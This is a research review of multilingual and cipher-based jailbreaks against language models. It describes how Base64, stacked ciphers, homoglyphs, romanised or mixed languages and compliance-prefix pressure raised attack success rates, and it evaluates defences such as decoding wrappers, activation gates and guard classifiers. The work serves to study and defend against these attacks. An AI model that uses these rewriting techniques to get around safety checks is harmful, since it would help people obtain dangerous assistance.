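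Comprehension can fall even further when the text is inside an image. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, sent six models harmful requests in English, Welsh and Tamil, both as text and as images of text. Image requests succeeded 22.4% of the time in English but 8.6% in Welsh and Tamil. The models properly understood 2.8% of the Welsh and Tamil images, compared with 44.8% of requests typed in those languages, so the lower success rate is another case of what Malik and colleagues call "safety-by-failure".

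GPT-4o was the one large exception. Its success rate was 10% for English text, 13% for an English image, 24% for Welsh text and 86% for a single Welsh image, while both predictions are below 30%. But Broomfield and colleagues used a very lenient standard, counting a request as a success if any of three replies scored above zero for harmful help. For Welsh and Tamil images, they also counted more successes than requests that the models had properly understood. Some of the 86% may therefore be replies that engaged only slightly with the request, though such a large jump on one model deserves another test.

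### The same cipher in several languages

No study found so far adequately tests whether a cipher weakens refusal more in one language than in another. Such a study would need to apply the same cipher to the same requests in at least two languages, and also test the requests without the cipher in each language. Yuan and colleagues compared English and Chinese but used mostly different encodings for the two languages, and the experiments above combine languages with logic, misspellings, pseudo-words or images instead of ciphers.

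In a separate experiment that came close to testing this, Broomfield and colleagues disguised English requests with word substitution and asked for the answer in Welsh, Tamil or a Caesar cipher. In single-message attacks, success ranged from 11% to 84% across models with Welsh answers and from 12% to 36% with Tamil ones. GPT-4 was more vulnerable with Welsh (58%) than with Tamil (19%), while Claude 3 Opus was more vulnerable with Tamil (36%) than with Welsh (11%). But the requests were always in English, and the researchers never asked for an ordinary English answer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the disguise from that of the answer's language.

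*Rashid* (2026) applied the same kind of cipher to several languages, but to study how models learn a new language from a few examples. The researchers substituted the letters in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish, French and Polish texts and asked a model to decipher them without the key. For every language, the output was close to random and scored below 5 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how closely a text matches a reference. The model consistently guessed that the hidden language was English, except for Polish, which it often identified correctly. The study didn't measure refusal.

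This result suggests that recovering the original text could be a serious obstacle. It doesn't show that models can't read familiar ciphers in Hindi, because an unknown key is much harder than a Caesar shift that the prompt explains. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) provides similar evidence. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled some common ciphers well but struggled with Bacon's cipher, which is simple but rare and makes a text nearly eight times as long in tokens. Caesar ciphers are common in English text on the web but probably very rare in romanised Hindi.

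English and Swahili would be good languages for a first experiment because both use Latin letters, so a Caesar cipher can be applied to either without romanisation. Researchers would need harmful and matched harmless requests in plain English, plain Swahili, ciphered English and ciphered Swahili. They would also need to test separately whether the model can recover the meaning, because a lower refusal rate for ciphered Swahili would be informative only if the model could still read it.

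### Which combinations add, cancel or reach a ceiling

The strongest evidence of compounding comes from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-3.1-70B, where an adversarial prompt became far more effective in some languages. On most of the speech models, the effects of language mixing and pseudo-words roughly add, though they may compound on Qwen3-Omni. Combined rewritings can cancel each other's effects when the model can no longer read the prompt well, as probably happened with logic in Bengali on Llama-3.1-8B, or when the added part is a familiar jailbreak template, as on GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B. Success rates are already so high on Gemma-1.1-7B and Mistral-7B with templates, and on the two Gemini 2.5 models that Addagada tested, that combining rewritings can add little.

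The same two changes can therefore compound on one model and cancel on another, and the amount of training text in a language doesn't predict which will happen. None of these experiments covers the strongest current models. Franco found that Base64 and character ciphers almost never worked by themselves on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. But GPT-4o's results in Bengali show that two changes that do little alone can work much better together.

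## Why safety training does not carry over to rewritten requests

If a model's refusals depend on how a request is written, it must have learned something narrower in safety training than a general rule against helping with harm. The most influential explanation for this dates from 2023, and researchers have since tested parts of it.

### Two causes of failure

One of the two causes Wei and colleagues proposed is mismatched generalisation, in which pretraining gives a model abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. GPT-4 probably picked up Base64 from the web and learned to follow instructions written in it, but its safety training probably contained no Base64 requests to refuse.

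The other cause, competing objectives, can make safety training fail even when a request is written in ordinary language. Developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. GPT-4 answered 22% of 32 harmful requests when the prompt told it to begin its reply with an enthusiastic agreement, and 6% when the required opening was only "Hello!". In ordinary text, a refusal rarely follows an enthusiastic agreement, so a model that has written one tends to go on to answer the request.

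The two causes lead to different predictions.

| | If coverage is the problem | If objectives compete |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher | It works only if the model can read it and safety training left it out | The instructions around the cipher do the work, and would also work in plain English |
| Language | Refusal is weakest where pretraining covers a language much better than safety training does | The same pressure works in any language in which the model follows instructions well |
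| Mixture | A combination can escape safety training that covers each part | Adding pressure helps, but adding another rewriting does not |

Many cipher jailbreaks combine the cipher with other techniques. In the 2023 experiments by Yuan and colleagues, much of the effect came from example answers in the prompt, which also worked in ordinary English. When Wei and colleagues added two kinds of pressure to comply to Base64 requests, the success rate rose from 34% to 56% on GPT-4 and from 38% to 66% on Claude v1.3. Adding up the separate effects would predict 75% for GPT-4 and 54% for Claude, so the techniques may have reinforced each other on Claude but not on GPT-4. The test used only 32 requests, so neither difference from the prediction is strong evidence.

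*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) predicts that techniques a model resists one at a time may succeed together, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten ciphers and twenty languages make 200 pairs, not counting prompts that mix two languages.

Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not by itself close the gaps in safety training or resolve the conflict between training objectives. A larger model has more abilities that safety training must cover. The conflict comes from the training method. OpenAI's InstructGPT method, for example, penalised the model for moving too far from its pretrained state even while it learned to be safe.

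Coverage in safety training is hard to test on commercial models because their developers don't publish the training data, and it is easy to blame any failure on missing examples afterwards. Coverage is also a matter of degree. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Qwen2.5-7B's refusals carried over fairly well to nearby forms of Arabic but poorly to a new script. It refused 77.1% of harmful requests in Levantine Arabic, 73.8% in Egyptian Arabic and 72.9% in noisy Arabic text, all somewhat below its rate in standard Arabic, but only 30.0% in Arabizi. Llama-3-8B's refusals carried over to all of these forms, and it refused 83.8% of requests even in Arabizi. These rates don't show whether a model refuses less in Arabizi because it lacks safety examples or because it understands Arabizi poorly.

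### One model at three stages of training

Tülu 3 allows a more controlled test. This published recipe from the Allen Institute for AI turns the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B into a chat model in three stages, and the institute released the model after each one. Zhang and colleagues gave all three versions the same 100 harmful and 100 matched harmless requests, in plain text and in homoglyphs.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning |
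|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: harmful refused | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Plain: harmless refused | 45% | 17% | 16% |
| Plain: harm gap | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Homoglyphs: harmful refused | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Homoglyphs: harmless refused | 79% | 61% | 48% |
| Homoglyphs: harm gap | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Difference between the gaps | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

From the first stage to the last, the harm gap rose by 0.25 in plain text and by 0.26 in homoglyphs (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.38). The homoglyph gap remained about as far behind the plain-text gap as it was at the start. The larger difference at the middle stage could be chance. Results for two other character encodings also improved, but the models often repeated those prompts instead of answering them, so those measurements are unreliable.

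The whole gain from the later training stages carried over to homoglyph requests. If those stages contained no homoglyphs, a strict version of mismatched generalisation would predict no improvement on such requests. But most of the gain was a drop in needless refusals. Tülu's training data include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to teach the model when it need not refuse, and the model evidently applied this training to disguised text too. The comparison is much weaker evidence about whether learning to refuse carries over, because the first copy already refused 99% of the harmful homoglyph requests.

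The homoglyph condition is catching up with the plain one in relative terms but not in absolute terms. The homoglyph gap rose from 36% of the plain gap to 58%, while the difference between the two gaps stayed at about 0.35.

The remaining difference isn't necessarily due to a lack of coverage in the training data either. In the finished Tülu model, most of the loss in the harm gap came from the sentence announcing an encoding, and little came from the letters themselves. Zhang and colleagues compared stages of one training recipe and did not vary the data. A direct test would train two copies of the same checkpoint and give only one of them safety examples written in homoglyphs, including both harmful and harmless requests. Several teams have run experiments closer to this with languages.

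### Safety training in more languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) gives the clearest support for the coverage explanation. The researchers first disabled the model's refusals by removing the refusal direction, so that any refusals after retraining would reflect the new training. They then preference-tuned it on data in 12 European languages. Training in English alone did not make the model safe in the other languages, but training in many languages could do so without lowering scores on a multilingual exam benchmark. Most European languages have plenty of text online, so the result may not extend to languages with less, such as Yoruba or Lao.

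*MPO* (2025) measures how strongly the model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one in English, or whichever language it handles best, then trains it to have an equally strong preference in other languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) instead changes a small part of the model's weights without further training. The second study tested both methods on Llama-3.2-1B with 313 harmful requests per language. The table gives the share of unsafe replies.

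| Language | Original model | MPO | Weight editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Vietnamese | 9.9% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Chinese | 19.5% | 7.0% | 8.6% |
| Thai | 22.0% | 7.3% | 9.6% |
| Indonesian | 33.2% | 22.4% | 12.1% |
| Hebrew | 34.8% | 43.1% | 36.7% |
| Japanese | 47.6% | 24.9% | 25.9% |
| Bengali | 57.2% | 48.6% | 46.0% |

The average share of unsafe replies falls from 28% to 20% with MPO and 18% with weight editing, but nearly half the replies in Bengali remain unsafe, and the share in Hebrew rises. The model is very small, and larger ones may respond better to both methods. *MPO* reports improvements over earlier methods on Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5.

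Both methods still leave some languages far behind others. In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to close this gap for all languages at once, using translated prompts but no translated answers. During ordinary safety training, they also run each prompt through the model in several languages and take the activations at its last token. A small trainable layer converts these activations into one vector per language, which is then scaled to length 1. The method trains the model to make these vectors lie along one line.

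To measure this, the researchers place the vectors side by side in a matrix and calculate its singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. If all the vectors lie along one line, every value except σ₁ is zero. The added penalty is

−log( e^(σ₁/τ) / (e^(σ₁/τ) + e^(σ₂/τ) + …) ),

where τ controls how sharply it responds. With two languages and a cosine of c between their vectors, where c is at least 0, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). If English and Swahili versions of a request have perpendicular vectors, both values are 1 and the penalty is 0.69 (for τ = 1). At a cosine of 0.6 it is 0.43, and for identical vectors it is 0.22.

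The penalty makes translations look alike to the model, but it doesn't teach the model which requests are harmful. The model learns that from ordinary safety training, which can then take effect in every language at once. Bu and colleagues trained and tested with ten languages, including Swahili, Pashto and Kurdish. They report that safety in all of them rose to about the English level, with less variation between languages, and that languages outside the training also improved. They checked for side effects by measuring accuracy on exam questions, which is a poor way to detect needless refusals.

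This result fits the evidence that many models represent harm in other languages, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. Aligning the vectors could strengthen that signal without any examples of refusals in Swahili. In principle, the same penalty could apply to a homoglyph or Arabizi version as if it were another language, but Bu and colleagues used only translations.

### Teaching a model to reason about a policy

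Standard refusal training pairs harmful requests with short refusals. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) notes that this training generalises poorly to jailbreaks unlike those in the data. One alternative is to teach the model the reasons for refusing. In *Deliberative alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI describe training the company's o-series reasoning models on the text of its safety policies and teaching them to work out which rules apply before answering. They report that the method makes models more resistant to jailbreaks while reducing needless refusals, and that it generalises better to prompts outside the training data, including encoded and multilingual ones.

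The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says new AI safety approach may apply to AGI* describes one of OpenAI's examples, in which a user asks in encoded text for help with something illegal. In its written reasoning, the model decodes the message, compares it with the policy and declines. The decoding may matter as much as the policy, because it turns the request into plain English, the kind of text that the model's safety training covered. The open models in Bin Safi's study also often resumed refusing when they decoded a request first. One example can't separate the effect of decoding from that of the policy, or show how often the method works.

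Reasoning learned in one language doesn't automatically carry over to others. Al Sahili (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on policy-based reasoning. Tuning on translated prompts and reasoning worked better than tuning only in English, often even on English tests. This was a five-week student project on one small model, so the result is only suggestive. Smaller models usually learn such reasoning from a larger one, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that larger teacher models gave safer responses on the training data.

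This work largely leaves out prompts that mix languages. *ACTR* (2026), a method for keeping a model's reasoning and reply equally safe across languages, mainly tests single-language prompts and leaves code-switching to future work. A reasoning model given a request in a mix of Hindi and English has to choose a language to reason in, and nobody has shown that it stays safe after making that choice.

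### A shared mechanism for harmful answers

All these methods try to extend refusal to more kinds of text. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked instead at how a model writes a harmful answer once it has failed to refuse. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken copies of three open models and gave each weight W in the model a score,

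score = W × (rate at which the loss changes as W changes).

The loss is lower when the model assigns the harmful answer a higher probability. A strongly negative score means that setting the weight W to zero would make that answer less likely, so the weight helps produce it. The researchers selected the most negative weights, excluded any that also mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero. They removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-weight model.

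They then tested the models on harmful requests in English and nine other languages, including Chinese, Swahili and Javanese. Each pair in the table gives the StrongREJECT scores, from 0 (harmless) to 1, before and after removing the weights. The two language columns average all ten languages.

| Model | Plain requests | With an English jailbreak template | Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.085 → 0.005 | 0.238 → 0.001 | Could not decode |
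| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.064 → 0.011 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.139 → 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.066 → 0.017 | 0.337 → 0.002 | 0.112 → 0.027 |

Harmfulness fell in every language on every model, even though the researchers had used English requests to find the weights. Among the plain requests, the result was weakest for Swahili on Qwen2.5-32B, where the harmfulness score fell from 0.131 to 0.049. Weights chosen from answers about malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

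This suggests that a model must use much the same internal mechanisms to write a harmful answer whether the request is in Swahili, Base64 or English. If so, the gaps in coverage are mainly in refusal, and a fix to those shared mechanisms wouldn't need examples of every cipher and language. The pathways that lead to refusal do seem to differ between languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that languages sharing more safety pathways with high-resource languages were safer, and lost more safety when the researchers blocked those pathways.

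The multilingual and Base64 tests used only harmful requests, and the altered models refuse more in general, so it is unclear how much of the drop in harmful answers in Swahili came from the missing machinery and how much from extra refusals. The models became more cautious about harmless financial questions, for example, and lost the most ability on tests of following instructions. In the main experiments, harmful answers stayed rare even when the researchers prevented the models from refusing, but the models then often wrote incoherent text. Fine-tuning on just 30 harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so the models still had the knowledge.

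Orgad and colleagues also followed Olmo 3 through its training. After supervised fine-tuning, removing weights reduced harmful answers mainly by making the model refuse, and the effect collapsed when they disabled refusal. From preference tuning onwards, removing weights still reduced harmful answers with refusal disabled. Safety training may therefore change more than the decision to refuse, even though refusal remains easy to bypass.

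### Does greater ability help the attacker or the model?

A model's ability to read disguised text can help an attacker. For example, Base64 worked on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5. Handa and colleagues found the same with two layers of cipher, which only GPT-4o could decode among the four models they tested. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 40% of the time with one cipher and 78% with two.

But a model also has to read a request to recognise the harm in it. In the same study, GPT-4o resisted most Base64 requests although it could decode them all. Bin Safi contrasts two explanations for failures on rewritten text. One is that safety is tied to the script, in which case training on more scripts should fix the problem. The other is that the model can't read the request, in which case such training does nothing, and what looks like unsafe compliance is often the model misunderstanding the request. Neither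 explanation fits models such as Qwen3-4B, which can usually identify the meaning of an Arabizi request when asked but rarely acts on it.

The two sides are probably describing different stages of the same development. A weak model can't read a cipher, so it gives no useful answer. A somewhat stronger model can read it, but its refusal training doesn't yet apply. A still stronger model reads it well enough to treat it like any other request, and refuses. If so, the danger would rise and then fall as models improve, peaking at a different point for each cipher, language and mixture. But better reading alone doesn't guarantee refusal. GPT-4o read requests under two layers of cipher and answered most of them.

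Standard ciphers almost never worked in Franco's tests of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which suggests that the strongest models can resist familiar kinds of rewriting. Anthropic could have achieved this with wider safety training, better reasoning or both, but the results don't show which.

Most of the attacks that worked in those tests gave the request a respectable purpose, which *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* classes as a case of competing objectives. The conflict between helping and refusing therefore appears to be the larger remaining weakness in these models, at least for plain English and single standard ciphers. Franco did not test a cipher in Swahili or any other combination of a cipher with language switching, where the coverage explanation would predict the most failures.

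## Defences that decode, recalibrate or classify

Developers cannot put every combination of cipher, script and language into safety training. Other defences leave the model's parameters unchanged and fix one step between the request and the reply. A developer can have the model decode a request before answering it, strengthen the harm signal in its activations, or add a separate classifier that checks requests and replies. Most public tests of these defences use open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters or small commercial models, and hardly any use prompts that have been rewritten in two ways at once.

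### Decoding the request first

Bin Safi tested a wrapper that needs no training. The model first rewrites the request in its original script, for example turning "a3tini wasfet khobz" back into أعطني وصفة خبز. The wrapper then sends the rewrite to the model as a new request. The test used 50 harmful requests in each of Arabizi, ITRANS and leetspeak on five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Refusals rose in eleven of the fifteen combinations, stayed level in one and fell in three.

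The best result was for Gemma-3-4B on ITRANS, where decoding raised the refusal rate from 34% to 86%. The model refused all of the same requests when they were written in Devanagari, so decoding closed 52 points of the 66-point gap, or 79%. The table shows averages across the five models. Similarity measures how closely the model's decoded text matches the correct text, character by character, and has a maximum of 1.

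| Rewriting | Similarity of the decoded text | Refused as written | Refused after decoding | Refused in the original script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi in ITRANS | 0.90 | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| English in leetspeak | 0.78 | 51% | 59% | 99% |
| Arabic in Arabizi | 0.65 | 22% | 24% | 93% |

The wrapper works best where the model decodes well, but decoding quality accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the share of the gap closed. Across the fifteen combinations, the correlation between that share and similarity is 0.62. The changes in Arabizi, from −6 to +10 points, amount to at most five requests per model. On Llama-3.2-3B, which decoded leetspeak badly, the wrapper cut refusals from 74% to 42%.

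Fewer refusals do not necessarily mean more harm. Bin Safi found that a model sometimes decoded a harmful Arabizi word as a harmless one and gave a harmless answer. After decoding, at most 2% of replies contained specific harmful content, but the figure was only 1.5% without the wrapper, so the experiment can't show that decoding reduces harm on these models. Decoding mainly turned off-topic replies into refusals. It might help more on a model that understands rewritten requests well enough to answer them.

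Decoding gets harder when a request has two layers. If a model preserves the decisive word 80% of the time at each layer, and the errors are independent, the word survives both layers only 64% of the time. The real loss could well be greater, because the model decodes the inner layer from text that already contains mistakes. In the enciphered Hindi bread request, "urwl" stands for "roti". If the model writes "roli" instead, the sentence becomes a request for a recipe for the red powder used in Hindu ceremonies. That request is also sensible, so nothing would alert the model to its mistake. Models also use their knowledge of a language to repair decoding errors, as Handa and colleagues found with random strings, and most models know romanised Hindi less well than English.

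A wrapper for stacked rewritings would also have to identify the layers and the order in which to remove them. Bin Safi tested only single rewritings and told the model which script to produce.

### Recalibrating the harm signal

Decoding doesn't help with a plain Swahili request, which is already in its normal form. The trouble there is often that the model represents the harm too weakly to trigger a refusal. Aziz and colleagues built what they call a few-shot latent gate to correct this while the model runs:

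1. Compute a harmfulness direction for each of ten high-resource languages, and find ten perpendicular axes that together cover those directions.
2. Score each training request along the ten axes. The training set has 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests in each high-resource language, plus 32 of each in the target language.
3. Fit a logistic classifier to the ten scores, and choose the threshold above which it calls a request harmful.
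4. For a new request above the threshold, add the shared harmfulness direction to the model's activations at one layer. For a request below the threshold, remove the direction.

The gate adds the same amount in every language. That amount is the upper quartile of scores for harmful requests in the high-resource languages minus the lower quartile of scores for harmless ones. If those quartiles were 9 and 2, the gate would add 7, enough to move a weak harm signal into the range where the model normally refuses.

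The researchers measured selectivity, which is the harm gap calculated with general harmless instructions instead of matched requests. They compared the gate with CAST and AdaSteer, two earlier methods that also steer a model through its activations, and gave all three the same data. The table shows averages across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and six low-resource languages.

| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
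|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| Few-shot gate | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

CAST does no better than the unmodified models, and AdaSteer does much worse because it refuses more than half of the harmless requests. The gate improves on the unmodified models by about 20 points. It barely affects scores on a multilingual exam benchmark and adds at most 2.2% to the response time.

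Some individual results were worse than the averages. With the gate, Qwen2.5-7B refused 87.2% of harmful Yoruba requests, twice as many as without it, but it also refused 48.6% of harmless ones, up from 39.8%.

If the classifier mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, the gate removes the direction and erases whatever harm signal the model had. This probably explains why refusals of harmful Khmer requests on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 44.8% to 25.3% when the researchers used no examples from the target language. With the 32 examples of each kind, refusals rose to 58.2%.

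The same thing could happen with a cipher or a mixture of languages that the classifier had never seen. Calibrating the gate for every combination would require many sets of examples, though a developer could generate the enciphered ones automatically. Separate calibration may not always be necessary. On Gemma-2-9B, a classifier calibrated on one low-resource language worked almost as well on the others (average F1 scores of 0.912 and 0.908, where 1 is perfect), but on Llama the score fell from 0.804 to 0.628.

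The gate also needs a harm signal to work with, and ciphers leave less of one. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, trained a classifier on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. To choose a layer, they looked for the one where a sentence and its translation are most alike compared with unrelated sentences:

U-Score = average cosine between translations − average cosine between unrelated sentences.

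A score near zero means the model represents a translation as if it were an unrelated sentence. The score was much lower for 20 ciphers and encodings of English than for natural languages. The classifier was also less accurate on them, at 73.1% compared with 86.2% for 53 natural languages, although its training data included some of the ciphers. Several of the test sets contain only harmful prompts, so these averages are weak evidence about false alarms. The researchers enciphered only English prompts, so it is unclear how accurate the classifier would be on enciphered Swahili.

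### Guard models on mixed languages

A guard model is a separate classifier that labels a request or a reply as safe or unsafe. Developers can add one without changing the language model itself. *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2024) tested four guards on the MultiJail requests in English, in other languages and in Yoo and colleagues' mixed-language versions. *MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a new guard and compared it with five others on new mixed-language versions of the same requests.

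Both studies report F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. All the MultiJail requests are harmful, so every alarm is correct, and the share caught follows from the score:

share caught = F1 / (2 − F1).

The table gives these shares for seven of the guards. They are approximate where the published score is an average over languages.

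| Guard | Test | English | Translated | Mixed languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Defensive | 2024 | 90% | 72% | 76% |
| MD-Judge | 2024 | 86% | 23% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2024 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 2025 | 77% | – | 30% |
| WildGuard | 2025 | 91% | – | 69% |
| GuardReasoner | 2025 | 91% | – | 87% |
| MrGuard | 2025 | 97% | – | 94% |

All seven guards catch fewer requests in mixed languages than in English. But in the 2024 test, mixed-language requests were no harder for the guards to catch than translated ones. Aegis-Defensive and MD-Judge caught more of the mixed requests than of the translated ones, perhaps because the mixed prompts are partly in English.

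MrGuard is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that explains its reasoning before it gives a label. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini translate English training prompts into Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian, and then write harder versions with slang and local references. They judged difficulty by translating each version back into English and measuring how much the result differed from the original. They trained MrGuard on the easy versions before the hard ones.

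The explanations may matter more than the extra languages. GuardReasoner, which also reasons before it answers, lost only four points on mixed prompts despite being trained entirely on English data. WildGuard, which was trained on English data but does not reason first, lost about 22 points. The two guards differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

Neither of these mixed-language tests includes harmless prompts, so the results can't show whether MrGuard detects harm in mixed text or tends to flag any mixed text as harmful.

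### Detectors that compare meaning across languages

Some detectors are designed to ignore the language of a prompt. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, trained a small classifier to give jailbreak prompts similar internal representations in all languages and to keep them apart from harmless prompts. They translated 540 English prompts into ten low-resource languages, then discarded translations that had lost the meaning and translated jailbreaks that no longer worked.

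On 660 test prompts, half of them harmless, the detector caught 97.3% of the jailbreaks, and its precision of 99.7% implies about one false alarm. When the researchers left out one language at a time from training, the F1 score on the omitted language averaged 97.1% and was lowest in Burmese, at 87.7%. These results are excellent, but each language had only 60 test prompts, which came from the same collection as the training prompts. They were also translations, so the results don't carry over to romanised or mixed text.

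The study also asked large commercial models to label each prompt as safe or unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught every jailbreak, but its precision of 85.5% implies that it also flagged about 17% of the harmless prompts. GPT-5 caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks and flagged about 9% of the harmless prompts. These models understood the languages, and most of their errors were harmless prompts labelled unsafe.

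In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) built a filter that needs no training. They collected 13,811 unsafe English prompts and turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The filter blocks a new prompt if its embedding is close enough to any of these. With false alarms held to about 1%, it caught 91.9% of standard jailbreak templates in English and 78.5% to 87.7% in Russian, Chinese and Arabic translation. On the most varied set of unsafe prompts, it caught 3.3% in English and 4.5% to 6.4% in translation.

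The filter does no better in English on the varied prompts, so language is evidently not the main obstacle there. Comparing prompts with known examples works when the new prompts are close copies. Enlarging the collection of examples also caused the filter to flag more safe prompts. In a separate test without the 1% limit, a quarter of the collection caught 95% of unsafe English prompts and flagged 63% of safe ones, while the full collection caught 98% and flagged 80%.

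### One request in three written forms

The most informative test of guards on romanised text is in Bangla. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) presents each of 10,245 prompts in Bangla script, in Latin letters and in a code-mixed form with about 40% of the words translated into English, Hindi or Urdu. It tests three existing guards on 2,049 of these prompts, about a third of which are safe. Each pair in the table gives the share of unsafe prompts flagged, then the share of safe prompts flagged.

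| Guard | Bangla script | Code-mixed | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.7% / 1.0% | 39.9% / 1.0% | 48.2% / 19.8% |
| PolyGuard | 67.3% / 2.3% | 64.8% / 2.4% | 39.6% / 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 69.7% / 10.6% | 67.7% / 9.9% | 37.1% / 4.7% |

Mixing in other languages makes little difference, but romanising the text nearly doubles the number of unsafe prompts that PolyGuard misses and more than doubles the number for IndicGuard. Romanisation also makes Llama Guard 3 worse at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. It flags slightly more unsafe prompts when they are romanised, but nearly twenty times as many safe ones.

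Kabir and colleagues then trained their own classifier, also called BanglaShield, on all three forms. It has 237 million parameters, a small fraction of the other guards' size, yet it missed at most 1.0% of unsafe prompts in any form. They also trained versions on one form at a time to see how well the learning carried over to the others. The scores below are F1 averaged over four severity levels, out of 100.

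| Training data | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on code-mixed | Tested on romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script only | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Code-mixed only | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Romanised only | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

A small classifier trained on Bangla script works well on mixed text, most of which is still in Bangla script, but poorly on text in Latin letters. This is good evidence that the written forms covered in training matter, at least for a classifier of this size. It also suggests that a guard needs examples in each script more than examples of each mixture.

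The near-perfect detection rate probably overstates how well BanglaShield would work in practice. One program romanised both the training and the test prompts, so the spelling is far more regular than in real messages. The safe prompts are also easy to recognise, because most are customer complaints that the researchers generated from product reviews with a few fixed templates. The researchers also never romanised a prompt that mixes Bangla and English, so the test has no Bangla equivalent of ordinary romanised Hindi-English sentences such as "mujhe bread banane ki recipe batao".

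### Laboratory classifiers and the limits of a guard

Companies can also check the model's reply. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier for requests and another that checks the reply as the model writes it. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples based on a written list of forbidden and permitted content. It also added altered copies of the examples, a step called data augmentation, and used large pools of harmless text to limit false alarms. Translated and enciphered copies are an obvious kind of augmentation because software can produce them from any example.

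Checking the model's reply as well as the request helps against requests rewritten to avoid detection. A request in mixed Hindi and English may get past the request classifier, but if the model replies in plain English, the reply classifier has nothing to decode. This advantage disappears when the reply is also in an unusual form. The request classifier is partly there to catch attempts to get around the reply classifier.

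A guard can only detect harm in text that it can interpret. Guards run on every message, so developers usually make them much smaller than the models they protect, and a strong model may be able to interpret a request that its guard cannot. This limit applies to any cipher, script or mixture of them, and the problem gets worse as models improve unless their guards improve too.

Kabir and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Without a guard, GPT-4.1 mini complied with 44.2% of harmful requests in Bangla script and 53.0% in Latin script. With IndicGuard as a filter, the rates fell to 17.4% and 33.8%. The filter removed well over half of the harmful answers in Bangla script but only about a third in Latin script, which GPT-4.1 mini could evidently still read. These rates are rough, because the two judge models agreed only 48% of the time on whether a reply complied, and a third model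 settled most of the disputes.

A guard may still fail even if it understands requests as well as the model it protects. When GPT-4.1 mini acted as its own guard, compliance with romanised requests fell only from 53.0% to 43.1%. It could answer these requests but often classified them as safe.

Another way to narrow the gap is to classify the model's own activations, as Verma and colleagues do. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) also develops probes that do this, along with classifiers that judge a request and its reply together. Because a probe uses the model's own representation of the text, it doesn't depend on how well a separate guard model handles Hindi. It can still miss harm that the model represents only weakly, which is most likely with ciphers and low-resource languages.

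### The cost to people who write this way

Most people who write in romanised or mixed language aren't trying to get around a model's safeguards. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) note in *Going PLACES* that people in many parts of the Global South blend local languages with English in everyday communication. Bangla has roughly 250 million speakers, and many of them write it in Latin letters online. Few people use Base64 for ordinary conversation, so a service could refuse Base64 requests with little inconvenience to its users, but refusing Arabizi would shut out people who normally write that way.

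False alarms also matter more than their rates suggest, because harmless messages are much more common than harmful ones. If one in a thousand Bangla prompts were harmful, then at the rates Kabir and colleagues measured, Llama Guard 3 would flag about 23 harmless prompts for every harmful one it caught in Bangla script, and about 410 in romanised Bangla. The safe prompts in that test were mostly complaints about products, so many of the people blocked would be customers trying to complain.

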